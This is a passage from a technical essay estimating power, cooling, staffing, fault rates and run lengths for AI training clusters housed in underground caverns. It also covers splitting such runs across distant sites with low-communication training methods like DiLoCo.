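The gigawatt case would have an interruption every eight minutes, and the 200 MW case, with 75,000 accelerators, would have one every 40 minutes. Even if the newer chips and their connections were ten times as reliable, the gigawatt case would have an interruption about every 80 minutes.

A surface cluster of the same size would have this problem too. At the higher fault rate, the run would make almost no progress if every fault stopped it for ten minutes. The software therefore has to replace a failed machine with a working spare within seconds or a few minutes, and technicians can fix the fault later.

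The site should need few extra staff underground. Suppose half the 178 daily faults need hands-on work and each occupies two technicians for two hours. That makes 356 technician-hours a day, or about 45 eight-hour shifts, with about 15 technicians on duty at any time. Other people would look after the pumps, power equipment and drains. The total would be well within the 500 people assumed earlier when sizing the fresh air supply and refuges.

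In a cavern with a 2 km access tunnel, technicians could drive to the halls in about six minutes. A deep mine might add half an hour of travel at each end of an eight-hour shift, leaving seven hours for work, so the operator would need about a seventh more technicians. Keeping common spare parts underground would avoid extra trips.

Fewer people in the halls might even reduce faults. In Microsoft's two-year underwater test, less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside the capsule and the lack of people bumping equipment or pulling cables. However, the servers had no GPUs, and Teague and colleagues note that a less corrosive atmosphere does not reduce faults in optical connections, which are often the hardest to deal with. Filling a cavern with nitrogen would also make hands-on repairs dangerous. The operator would do better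 to keep the air clean and dry and let only trained technicians near the racks.

The roof needs maintenance too. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society recommends leaving instruments in the rock that trigger a warning if the rock moves too far, and regularly inspecting the bolts and sprayed concrete. In a two-storey hall, crews need a way to reach the roof above the upper floor without climbing over running machines. Nets or a light inner roof could catch small falling pieces, but they would have to leave the rock accessible.

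A flood warning or a blocked tunnel could keep everyone out for days. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a week without access would leave about 620 faults in need of hands-on repair. If each disabled one tray of four GPUs, the gigawatt case would lose 0.7% of its accelerators, which a small reserve could cover. If each disabled a 72-GPU rack, the loss would be 12%, and the operator would need about 620 spare racks already installed and running.

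## What if the run is smaller or slower?

Stretching a run from 100 days to nine months cuts the power it needs by almost two thirds. On current chips, even a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's, the biggest with a published estimate, would then need about 130 MW. Runs much longer than nine months gain little, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. A developer willing to wait a few years could match today's models with a far smaller cluster, though the best models would be better by then.

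### Trading power for time

Researchers measure a training run by the total number of additions and multiplications it performs, or operations:

operations = number of chips × speed × utilization × time

A chip's speed is the maximum number of operations it can do per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. With the same speed and utilization, a run that does the same number of operations over twice the time needs half as many chips and half the power. The total energy barely changes, because energy is power multiplied by time.

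Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ at 35% utilization. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so finishing the run in that time would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁴ × 8,640,000) ≈ 165,000 chips

At 1.4 kW of facility power per chip, the run's roughly 164,000 chips would draw 230 MW. Spread over 270 days, the same run would need 61,000 chips and 86 MW. The 1.4 kW figure is realistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 MW in March 2025, or 1.5 kW per chip.

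A current GPU is about 2.53 times as fast as an H100 and needs 2.7 kW of facility power, based on dividing the gigawatt case's power among its 375,000 GPUs. It therefore does about a third more work per watt than an H100. A 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's would need 65,000 of these GPUs and 175 MW.

Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives the latest estimate for a larger run, putting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, but warns that AI companies don't disclose the details. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the Astra run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 2.7 kW each, 100,000 GPUs draw about 270 MW, and the formula gives a training time of 131 days.

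| Run and chip | 100 days | 270 days | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, H100 | 165,000 chips, 230 MW | 61,000 chips, 86 MW | 560 GWh |
| Grok 4, current GPU | 65,000 chips, 175 MW | 24,000 chips, 65 MW | 420 GWh |
| GPT-6 Astra, current GPU | 131,000 chips, 350 MW | 48,000 chips, 130 MW | 840 GWh |

These figures assume 16-bit numbers. Chips work roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a run that used only 8-bit numbers would need about half the chips. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 8-bit speeds and 40% utilization to estimate that 300 MW could deliver 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. The table's assumptions give about 8 × 10²⁶ for the same power and time, so its power figures may be too high by a third or more.

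A slower run also loses a smaller share of its time to faults. The total number of faults depends on chips multiplied by days, so it stays the same, but the faults are spread over more days. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the 131,000 GPUs in the last row would have 62 interruptions a day, and the slower run's 48,000 would have 23. If each interruption stopped the run for five minutes, the faster run would lose 21% of its time and the slower one 8%.

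Slowing down helps much less if the heat goes into a closed store, because the store has to hold all the heat from the run. For the GPT-6 Astra run, a reservoir that warmed by 30°C would need about 24 million cubic meters of water, whether the run took 100 days or 270. Pipes, cables, coolers and rivers only have to handle the heat or power at each moment, so the 270-day run needs 37% as much capacity from them.

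### The longest useful run

A developer facing a two-year run would finish sooner by waiting nearly nine months to start. If chips and methods kept improving at recent rates, the run would then take less than nine months, and the model would be ready after about 17 months instead of 24.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a formula in *The longest training run*. A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline can start early and train for longer, or start late with better equipment. If the work the budget buys per day grows at a continuous yearly rate g, the run that does the most work by the deadline lasts 1 ÷ g years.

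Epoch AI has since updated the inputs. Computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Continuous growth rates are natural logarithms of these factors, so the best length is:

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 ÷ (0.30 + 1.10) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Power may be scarcer than money in a cavern, but using the 1.4-fold yearly growth in computation per watt instead gives nearly the same answer, 8.4 months.

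By the same formula, the optimal run length is 8.6 months, and the amount achieved by the deadline declines gradually on either side of it. A one-year run achieves 94% as much as an 8.6-month run, an 18-month run 70%, and a two-year run 46%. A 100-day run achieves 71%, so a developer with limited power has good reason to train for longer than that.

Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips, and therefore more power, to keep up the same growth.

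The argument depends on continued progress. If an embargo or an international agreement stopped a developer from getting better chips, only improvements in methods would make waiting worthwhile. The limit would then be 1 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.91 years, or about 11 months.

| What keeps improving | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 8.6 months |
| Methods only | 11 months |
| Chips only | 3.3 years |
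| Neither | No limit from this argument |

Freezing the hardware thus adds only about two months, because methods improve so much faster than hardware. Chip supply is also growing quickly at present. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The formula also assumes that a developer chooses its methods at the start and keeps them. If engineers could adopt most new methods partway through, they would lose less by starting early, and the limit would move toward the 3.3 years for chips alone. Replacing or adding chips during a run is easier, since new machines can continue from a checkpoint. In 2026, Sevilla and colleagues included these chip changes, along with growing budgets and improving methods, and got a limit of 10.2 months with their older growth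 rates. A cavern with no spare power could add new chips only by switching off old ones.

A government might also accept an inefficient run because it has no other site, or because it cares more about keeping power use low than about finishing early. The formula shows how inefficient such a run would be, but doesn't rule it out.

### Catching up with today's models

The power needed to match a particular model falls quickly after its release, partly because the leading chips do 40% more work per watt each year. Epoch AI puts the yearly gain at 26% for a broader set of chips, and Pilz and colleagues found 34% for the largest AI supercomputers.

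Better algorithms save even more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold.

A threefold saving in computation and a 1.4-fold gain in work per watt together cut the power needed for a given ability by a factor of 4.2 each year. But keeping up with the newest models takes more power each year. For that case, the table uses Epoch AI and EPRI's forecast of 2.2- to 2.9-fold yearly growth. Both calculations start from a 100-day run the size of GPT-6 Astra.

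| Years from now | Power to match GPT-6 Astra | Power to match the frontier of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 MW | 350 MW |
| 1 | 83 MW | 770–1,010 MW |
| 2 | 20 MW | 1,700–2,900 MW |
| 3 | 5 MW | 3,700–8,500 MW |

The middle column is quite uncertain because Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to sixfold a year, which puts the figure after two years between 5 and 45 MW. The developer would also have to know the new methods, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. If the developer used the better methods on the original chips, the run would still need about 39 MW after two years.

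As data centers grow, a training run of a given size takes up less of the largest site's capacity, even without better algorithms. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site in December 2025 could do more than 20 runs of that size each month. By the end of 2027, one Microsoft site should be able to do over 225.

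PC Gamer reports that OpenAI's next step is to bring 400,000 GPUs online. At 2.7 kW each, they would draw about 1,070 MW, slightly more than the gigawatt case. New caverns would take about four years to build even in a crash program, and by then a few megawatts might be enough to train a model as good as GPT-6 Astra. So a country that only wanted to match today's best model would have little reason to build caverns for a gigawatt, but keeping up with the leaders would probably take several gigawatts.

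### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

Besides the final training run, a developer needs chips to serve users and to run the experiments that help it choose the data and settings. Under Epoch AI's roughly equal split among these three uses, a developer whose final run draws 350 MW uses about a gigawatt in total.

A large training run competes for chips with other uses, such as serving users. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs, occupying about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible". The article cites an estimate that serving users took 44% of the company's computing power. OpenAI reached 10²⁷ operations the following year, with newer chips and many more of them.

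Each experiment is a separate job, smaller than the final run, so it can be done in an ordinary data center above ground. A developer who wanted to keep everything in the cavern could do the experiments there first and then do the final run on the same racks. If the experiments took as much computation as the final run, the project would take 200 days instead of 100 but need no extra power.

Developers could also serve users from another site. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, fills 10 terabytes if each parameter takes one byte, so a technician could carry it out of the cavern on a few storage drives.

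Reinforcement learning is harder to move elsewhere because it is part of training. The model attempts many tasks, software or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that OpenAI put as much of this later training into GPT-5 as it could. Going further would have required data it lacked, or more experiments than it had the time or computing power to run.

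Generating the attempts uses chips less efficiently than the earlier training, because a model writes its answers piece by piece and the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Suppose a third of a run's operations go into this work and achieve 10% utilization instead of 35%. The run then needs this many times more chips, or time:

(⅔ ÷ 0.35 + ⅓ ÷ 0.10) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.8

The extra power would be somewhat less than 80%, since chips draw less power while they wait. Other sites could generate some of the attempts and send back the results, but the cavern would then depend on a steady connection to them.

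### From 1,000 MW down to 10 MW

The next table scales down the gigawatt case. It assumes current GPUs at 35% utilization, cooling water that warms by 10°C and air that warms by 15°C.

| | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW | 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 375,000 | 75,000 | 19,000 | 3,750 |
| Operations in 100 days | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations in 270 days | 7.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
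| Time for 10²⁷ operations | 35 days | 174 days | 1.9 years | 9.5 years |
| Rack places | 7,000 | 1,400 | 350 | 70 |
| Cavern length (25 m wide, two storeys) | 1.4–2.1 km | 280–420 m | 70–105 m | 14–21 m |
| Cooling water | 24 m³/s | 4.8 m³/s | 1.2 m³/s | 0.24 m³/s |
| Air, if ventilation did all the cooling | 55,000 m³/s | 11,000 m³/s | 2,800 m³/s | 550 m³/s |
| Power swing without smoothing | 470 MW | 94 MW | 24 MW | 5 MW |

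At 1,000 MW, every limit matters except floor strength and, in good rock, space. The site needs a very large final heat sink, its own high-voltage supply and years of digging.

At 200 MW, space would not be a serious limit, because one hall as long as those at Baihetan would be enough. A modest river flowing at 16 m³/s could absorb the heat, and five ordinary 34.5 kV circuits could bring in the power. Digging would also be much less of an obstacle, since builders finished the similarly sized caverns at Ulriken in about three years. The site would still need liquid cooling, outdoor equipment to release the heat, and a grid connection that few mines have. 200 MW is the smallest of the four sizes that could repeat a run like GPT-6 Astra's within nine months.

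At 50 MW, the racks would fit in part of an existing mine, and one meter-wide pipe could carry the water. Even the air flow is within the range planned for large mines, though it would take about six big tunnels in each direction. Dense racks would still need liquid cooling. Power swings remain a problem, since Meta had trouble with them on a cluster of about 30 MW. In 270 days, the site could do about three quarters as many operations as training Grok 4 took.

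At 10 MW, most of the heat and power limits disappear. One large tunnel in each direction could carry nearly all the air, so the operator could use older, air-cooled racks. These would need more floor, roughly 5,000 square meters in all, which many mines have. A large mine might already have enough electricity, since the four main fans at Grasberg are rated at 20 MW. The ground could even be the final heat sink, since about 600 wells as deep as the Maryland hospital's could take the heat for 90 days in ideal conditions, and the hospital has 1,728. In 100 days, a site this small could still do more operations than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Bhatia gives for GPT-4.

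Some limits depend more on the site than on the computing load. A crew digging an access tunnel at 4 m a day needs 250 days for each kilometer, regardless of the hall's size. For a 50 MW site, a 2 km tunnel with a cross-section of 50 square meters would produce about 100,000 cubic meters of rock, more than twice the volume of the halls. At any size, the operator would also have to keep out groundwater and corrosive gases and provide two exits.

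A fire could destroy a larger share of a small site. The 350 racks of a 50 MW cluster would fit in one of the fire compartments planned for the gigawatt case, so a single fire could destroy all of them. Dividing the hall into four compartments would limit the direct loss to about 90 racks. Batteries would still need their own room, because supplying even 10 MW for five minutes takes 0.83 MWh, about 40 times the 20 kWh threshold of the American battery standard.

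## What if the run is spread across many caverns?

Caverns in one mountain could work together as a single cluster. Caverns hundreds of kilometers apart could too if the developer joined them with dedicated optical fiber, and the run would probably take only about 5% longer. Each site would need a smaller river and grid connection than a single large site would. The total heat would stay the same, but the developer would have to dig more tunnels and keep more spare equipment.

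### Caverns in one mountain

A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer. The six parallel caverns described earlier, with 45 m pillars between them, would be at most a few hundred meters apart, so the distance would add about 2 microseconds of delay. Halls at opposite ends of a 5 km mine would add about 25 microseconds.

Large surface clusters already work with longer delays. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta trains models on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. In 99% of cases, signals took no more than 40 microseconds within a building and 85 microseconds between buildings. The links between buildings could carry only a third to an eighth as much data per second as the links inside them, but the GPUs stayed busy.

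This works because Meta limits which chips communicate over the longer links. Chips that share a single calculation exchange partial results many times per step, so Meta keeps them in the same part of a building. Between buildings it uses data parallelism, in which each building works on different training data and combines its results with the others' during each step. Only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

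A mine could use the same arrangement, with tightly connected racks in each hall and data parallelism between halls, and would be a single site for networking purposes.

### The traffic between distant caverns

Over 1,000 km, the theoretical delay is about 5 milliseconds each way, or 10 milliseconds for a round trip. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about that far apart. The measured delay is about twice the theoretical one, presumably because the cable doesn't run straight and the equipment adds delay. It is still only 0.2% of a 10-second training step.

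The bandwidth needed depends mainly on the size of the model. Suppose each site holds a complete copy of a model with a trillion parameters. At each exchange, it sends a 2-byte correction for every parameter and receives the combined correction back:

1 trillion × 2 bytes × 8 bits = 16 terabits in each direction

exchange at every 10-second step: 2 × 16 ÷ 10 = 3.2 terabits a second

exchange every 100 steps: 2 × 16 ÷ 1,000 = 0.032 terabits, or 32 gigabits, a second

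Half of this traffic goes in each direction. The calculation assumes that data can flow throughout the step while the chips keep working. If the chips had to stop and wait, each exchange would have to finish in half a second to add only 5% to the run, which would require 32 terabits a second each way. Even that would fit on one pair of fibers, because standard equipment can send 64 wavelengths of light through a pair, each carrying 800 gigabits a second. A model ten times larger would need seven pairs.

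Each site adds up its own results before sending them, so adding chips to a site doesn't increase this traffic unless it shortens the steps. NVIDIA used this method in 2025 to train a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. The test used far fewer chips than the 375,000 accelerators in the gigawatt case, but it used ordinary synchronous training over a realistic distance.

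Shorter distances are even easier. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a webinar page from the vendor WEKA, advertises a cluster that joins separate data centers over 83 km of fiber. The page lists a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, nearly all of which is the time light takes to travel through the fiber.

Compressing each parameter from 16 bits to 4 would cut the two results above further, to 0.8 terabits and 8 gigabits a second. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber and found that a link could carry three times as many values at 5 bits each as at 16. At that rate, a single wavelength could carry a trillion values in about six seconds. The final error was 0.4% higher than with a perfect link, but Reddy measured this on a network with 22,000 parameters, so this is weak evidence about a frontier model.

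Compressed data also needs protection against errors. In Reddy's format, every 32 values share a scale factor, and flipping one in a million of the bits in these factors was enough to ruin the training of a small language model. Rounding errors can also build up if each site applies them differently. With 4-bit updates, the error in the small network was 86% higher after 640 exchanges, but this increase disappeared when the central copy of the model used the same rounded update as the sites.

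### Exchanging results less often

Most current versions of low-communication training build on DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. One round of DiLoCo works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the round began and sends out these changes.
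4. The system averages the changes from all the sites.
5. It applies the average to the model from the start of the round, along with some of the movement from earlier rounds. This momentum keeps the model moving in a consistent direction.
6. Every site receives the new model and starts the next round.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. This cuts average traffic by up to 500-fold. But the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer they train this way, the less their averaged change resembles the one synchronous training would have made.

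In the original version, the sites also have to wait while they exchange the whole update. When the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model over the internet, the machines worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, avoids most of this waiting by splitting the model into fragments and exchanging them one at a time in the background, with 4 bits per value. Epoch AI estimates that with these changes combined, training needs about 100 times less bandwidth than with simple data parallelism.

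Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. A central program collects a fragment from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and continues without the rest. A site that has failed can later copy the current model from another site and rejoin.

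In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, a cluster divided into eight independent groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single group that could shrink to avoid failed chips. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. The gigawatt case would gain less than the 150,000-chip cluster, because its 375,000 accelerators, at the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, would together fail about as often as 65,000 of the simulated chips.

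### How well it works

The largest published low-communication runs are small by frontier standards. NVIDIA's synchronous test is in the table for comparison.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA test, 2025 | 340 billion | 2, about 1,000 km apart | Every step |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Contributors on the internet | Every 100 steps, 8 bits per value |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Contributors on the internet | Compressed |
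| Covenant72B, under way in December 2025 | 72 billion | Contributors on the internet | DiLoCo with stronger compression |
| Google test, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions | Fragments in the background |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the Google run used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second and finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

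The evidence on quality is mixed. Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 study of DiLoCo, says that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing at this rate with the number of sites, the extra computation needed for the same result is:

5 sites: 1.5^(ln 5 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 1.37 times as much

20 sites: 1.5^(ln 20 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 1.79 times as much

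The gigawatt run, which could complete 10²⁷ operations in 35 days, would take 48 days across five sites or 63 days across twenty to train an equally good model.

Google's results look better. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss in models of up to 9 billion parameters trained in eight groups. Douillard gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with ordinary training, though benchmark averages might be too coarse to show a 1.5-fold difference in computation. The estimates for five and twenty sites may be too pessimistic, because the method has improved and seems to work better on larger models.

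No published run has tested this at close to frontier scale. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1, Consilience and a similar 8-billion-parameter model at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations, over 1,600 times the upper figure.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because one site can update the model while others generate the attempts it learns from. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines on the internet to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Systems like this can learn from attempts made by a model that is a few updates old, so the machines don't have to wait for each new version. Sending a complete trillion-parameter model to another cavern at 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes.

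### A 10 GW run on a ring of fiber

A developer that can afford its own fiber may not need low-communication training. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlined a synchronous 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites in a ring.

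The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and takes 5 × 10²⁸ operations to train, about 100 times as many as Grok 4. Each step lasts roughly 5 seconds, and the design allows a quarter of a second for the exchange:

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits a second ≈ 190 milliseconds

4,800 km × 5 microseconds = 24 milliseconds

The exchange takes about 215 milliseconds in total, so the run would take less than 5% longer even if all computing stopped during it. Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, but about 120 pairs of fibers could carry it.

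Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million. That estimate leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each of the 23 links would need 7,500 at each end, or 345,000 in total. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion, four times the original estimate. The network would still cost less than 1% of the roughly $240 billion for the buildings and computer racks.

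Despite these results, Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge single sites first and divide a run only when they can't get enough power in one place. Dividing a run requires long links that can fail and more complicated software, and each location has its own permits and labor market. A single site can also use future training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI thinks that at more than 10 GW, companies would prefer a network of sites, each using between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

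Since then, companies have enlarged their sites and connected them. *Multicluster training*, a page of Lockwood's technical notes, collects statements that Google trained Gemini at multiple sites and that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. It also quotes Microsoft on a network that carries up to 400 terabits a second between its AI data centers, 125 times the 3.2 terabits a second needed for a trillion-parameter model. SemiAnalysis forecast that four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, some about 50 miles (80 km) apart, would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

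Meta is preparing for longer distances. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe a network with petabits of bandwidth for its multi-site clusters and separate regional networks for sites farther apart. Li and colleagues write that power limits are forcing Meta to plan for regions more than 200 km apart. They tested such distances with spools holding up to 500 km of fiber. Many new models use only some of their parameters for each word, but training them still requires exchanging corrections for all of them, so it can be better to put different layers at different sites.

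*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks that connect clusters across regions. A developer with several caverns could therefore use equipment that the industry is already building for surface sites.

### Five sites or twenty

The next table shows the gigawatt case split into five sites of 200 MW or twenty of 50 MW. Each site is assumed to have two entrances and a 2 km access tunnel with a cross-section of 50 square meters.

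| | 1 site | 5 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power and heat | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Total accelerators | 375,000 | 375,000 | 375,000 |
| Cavern length per site | 1.4–2.1 km | 280–420 m | 70–105 m |
| River flow per site, 3°C rise | 80 m³/s | 16 m³/s | 4 m³/s |
| Power swing per site without smoothing | 470 MW | 94 MW | 24 MW |
| Most that a fire at one site can destroy | 100% | 20% | 5% |
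| Entrances | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Rock dug for access tunnels | 100,000 m³ | 500,000 m³ | 2 million m³ |

Cooling becomes easier because far more rivers have a dry-season flow of 16 m³/s than 80 m³/s. But the sites must be on different rivers or far apart on the same one. A river 50 m wide that carries 80 m³/s would flow about 170 km before losing two thirds of its extra heat to the air. Dividing the load doesn't make rock a better heat sink, because each site's cavern wall area shrinks along with its heat output.

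Smaller sites can also use narrower halls. A 50 MW site could have a hall 12.5 m wide and 140 to 210 m long. By Barton's formula, a roof of that width could stand unsupported in rock with a Q of about 100, compared with 550 for a 25 m roof. Most sites would still need bolts, but fewer. A single gigawatt site could use narrow halls too, so the main benefit of dividing the run is being able to use smaller areas of good rock and smaller mines.

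Local grids could supply 200 MW much more easily than a gigawatt, but the wait for a connection could still be long. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, nearly as long as the 58 months estimated for building a gigawatt cavern. Sites of 50 MW would fall below that threshold.

Each site would have smaller power swings, but in synchronous training they would happen at nearly the same moment everywhere. If all the sites were on one grid, the combined swing could still be 470 MW. With low-communication training, the sites would drift out of step and their swings would partly cancel. Twenty sites with random timing would typically produce a combined swing of about 105 MW.

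The clearest gain is protection against fire and flooding. If every site has a complete copy of the model, the run can continue after one site is lost. If one of five sites burned down halfway through a run, the developer would lose about 10% of the planned computing, compared with 50% if the whole cluster were in one place. Fire compartments in a single large site could limit the damage almost as well, but they wouldn't help if smoke or water closed the only access tunnels.

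Spreading the run across many caverns requires more digging for each rack, because every site needs its own access tunnel. Shorter tunnels would reduce the digging, and twenty crews could work at once, but the developer would also have to investigate the rock and obtain permits in twenty places. Fiber would cost little by comparison. At Epoch AI's price of about $53,000 per kilometer for laying it underground, a 1,000 km ring would cost about $53 million. A ring also keeps all the sites connected if the cable breaks in one place.

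Spare equipment is harder to share. A gigawatt site with five large transformers might keep one spare, while twenty small sites would need a spare each. The same applies to pumps and power cables. Splitting the run also increases the total number of spare computers needed. A single site might expect 620 faults during a week without access, and keep 670 spare computers in case the week is unusually bad. Twenty sites would need about 42 each, or 840 in total, because none could borrow from another.

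In the gigawatt case, repairs alone would keep about 15 technicians busy at any time. Five sites could have three technicians each without increasing the total. Twenty sites would each have less than one technician's work, but nobody should work alone underground, so they would need at least 40 technicians on duty. They would also need twenty teams to look after the pumps, drains and electrical equipment. Five sites therefore seem a better compromise than twenty, unless the grid or the rock can't support 200 MW in one place.
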